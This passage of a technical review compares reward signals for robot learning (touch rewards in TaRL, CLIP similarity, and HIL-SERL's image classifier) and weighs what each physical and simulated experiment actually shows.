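To check whether touch helped only by giving the policy more information, Wu and colleagues gave policies the touch recordings as input and trained them with and without the touch reward. The reward still improved learning. A hand-written reward that detected grasps was less effective at nut threading because it couldn't distinguish good movements from bad ones once the robot was holding the nut.

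For the physical robot, the touch model was trained on 40 successful and 40 failed demonstrations. The policies were trained on 180 other recordings, in which a person had labelled success and failure. Adding the touch reward to these labels raised success at picking up a cube from 37 to 97 per cent. In the peg task, it raised success at picking up the peg by 45 percentage points, but at inserting it by only 10.

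A robot that picks up the peg more often also gets more chances to insert it, so some of those 10 points may come from better grasping. The physical experiment is therefore stronger evidence that touch helps with grasping than that it guides the last few millimetres of insertion. The experiment didn't include a vision reward, so the only direct comparison of touch and vision is in simulation.

TaRL also discards the absolute strength of the contact. It divides all the recordings in a sequence by the largest value before passing them to the network. If a robot presses twice as hard throughout and the sensor deforms twice as much, the scaled recordings are the same. This helps the reward work with different objects, but it also means the reward can't enforce a limit on force.

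Touch can also improve learning without being part of the reward. *From Reach to Insert* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses touch to select important moments of contact for training and to help the critic, a network that estimates future return, evaluate the policy's actions. The method succeeded 67 per cent of the time with a clearance of 0.05 mm. It also reduced maximum force by 60 per cent and maximum torque by 44 per cent. These results show that touch is useful for tight insertion, but they don't isolate the effect of a touch reward.

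### The missing trial of CLIP similarity

No one appears to have published a trial in which a physical robot learned a contact-rich task from a CLIP similarity reward. Dang and Edelkamp retrained CLIP to recognise movements but tested the reward in simulation. A similarity reward might still work on a physical robot if the task has a clearly visible result, particularly if the robot has demonstrations to start from.

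The systems that did learn on physical robots can't settle the question, because they differ in much more than their rewards.

| | HIL-SERL | KAGI | TaRL, physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Trained image classifier | Trained classifier and distances | Human success labels and touch |
| Recorded data for the policy | Usually 20–30 demonstrations | 20 or 100 successful demonstrations, plus a public dataset | 90 successes and 90 failures |
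| Training on the robot | With human corrections | Alternates between a task and its reverse | None after recording |
| Most precise task | Computer and belt assembly | Stacking 3 cm cubes | Peg insertion |

HIL-SERL's higher success rates don't show that an image classifier is a better reward than distance or touch. Its operators corrected the robot during training, and its controller was designed for contact. The tasks, robots and learning algorithms also differ.

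A fair test would keep HIL-SERL's robot, cropped images, demonstrations and corrections, and replace only its classifier with a yes-or-no CLIP reward. A third version could train a classifier on CLIP's image vectors, using the same labelled images as HIL-SERL's classifier. If that version worked and the text-based reward didn't, CLIP's image vectors would contain the necessary detail, and the problem would be in matching them to a sentence.
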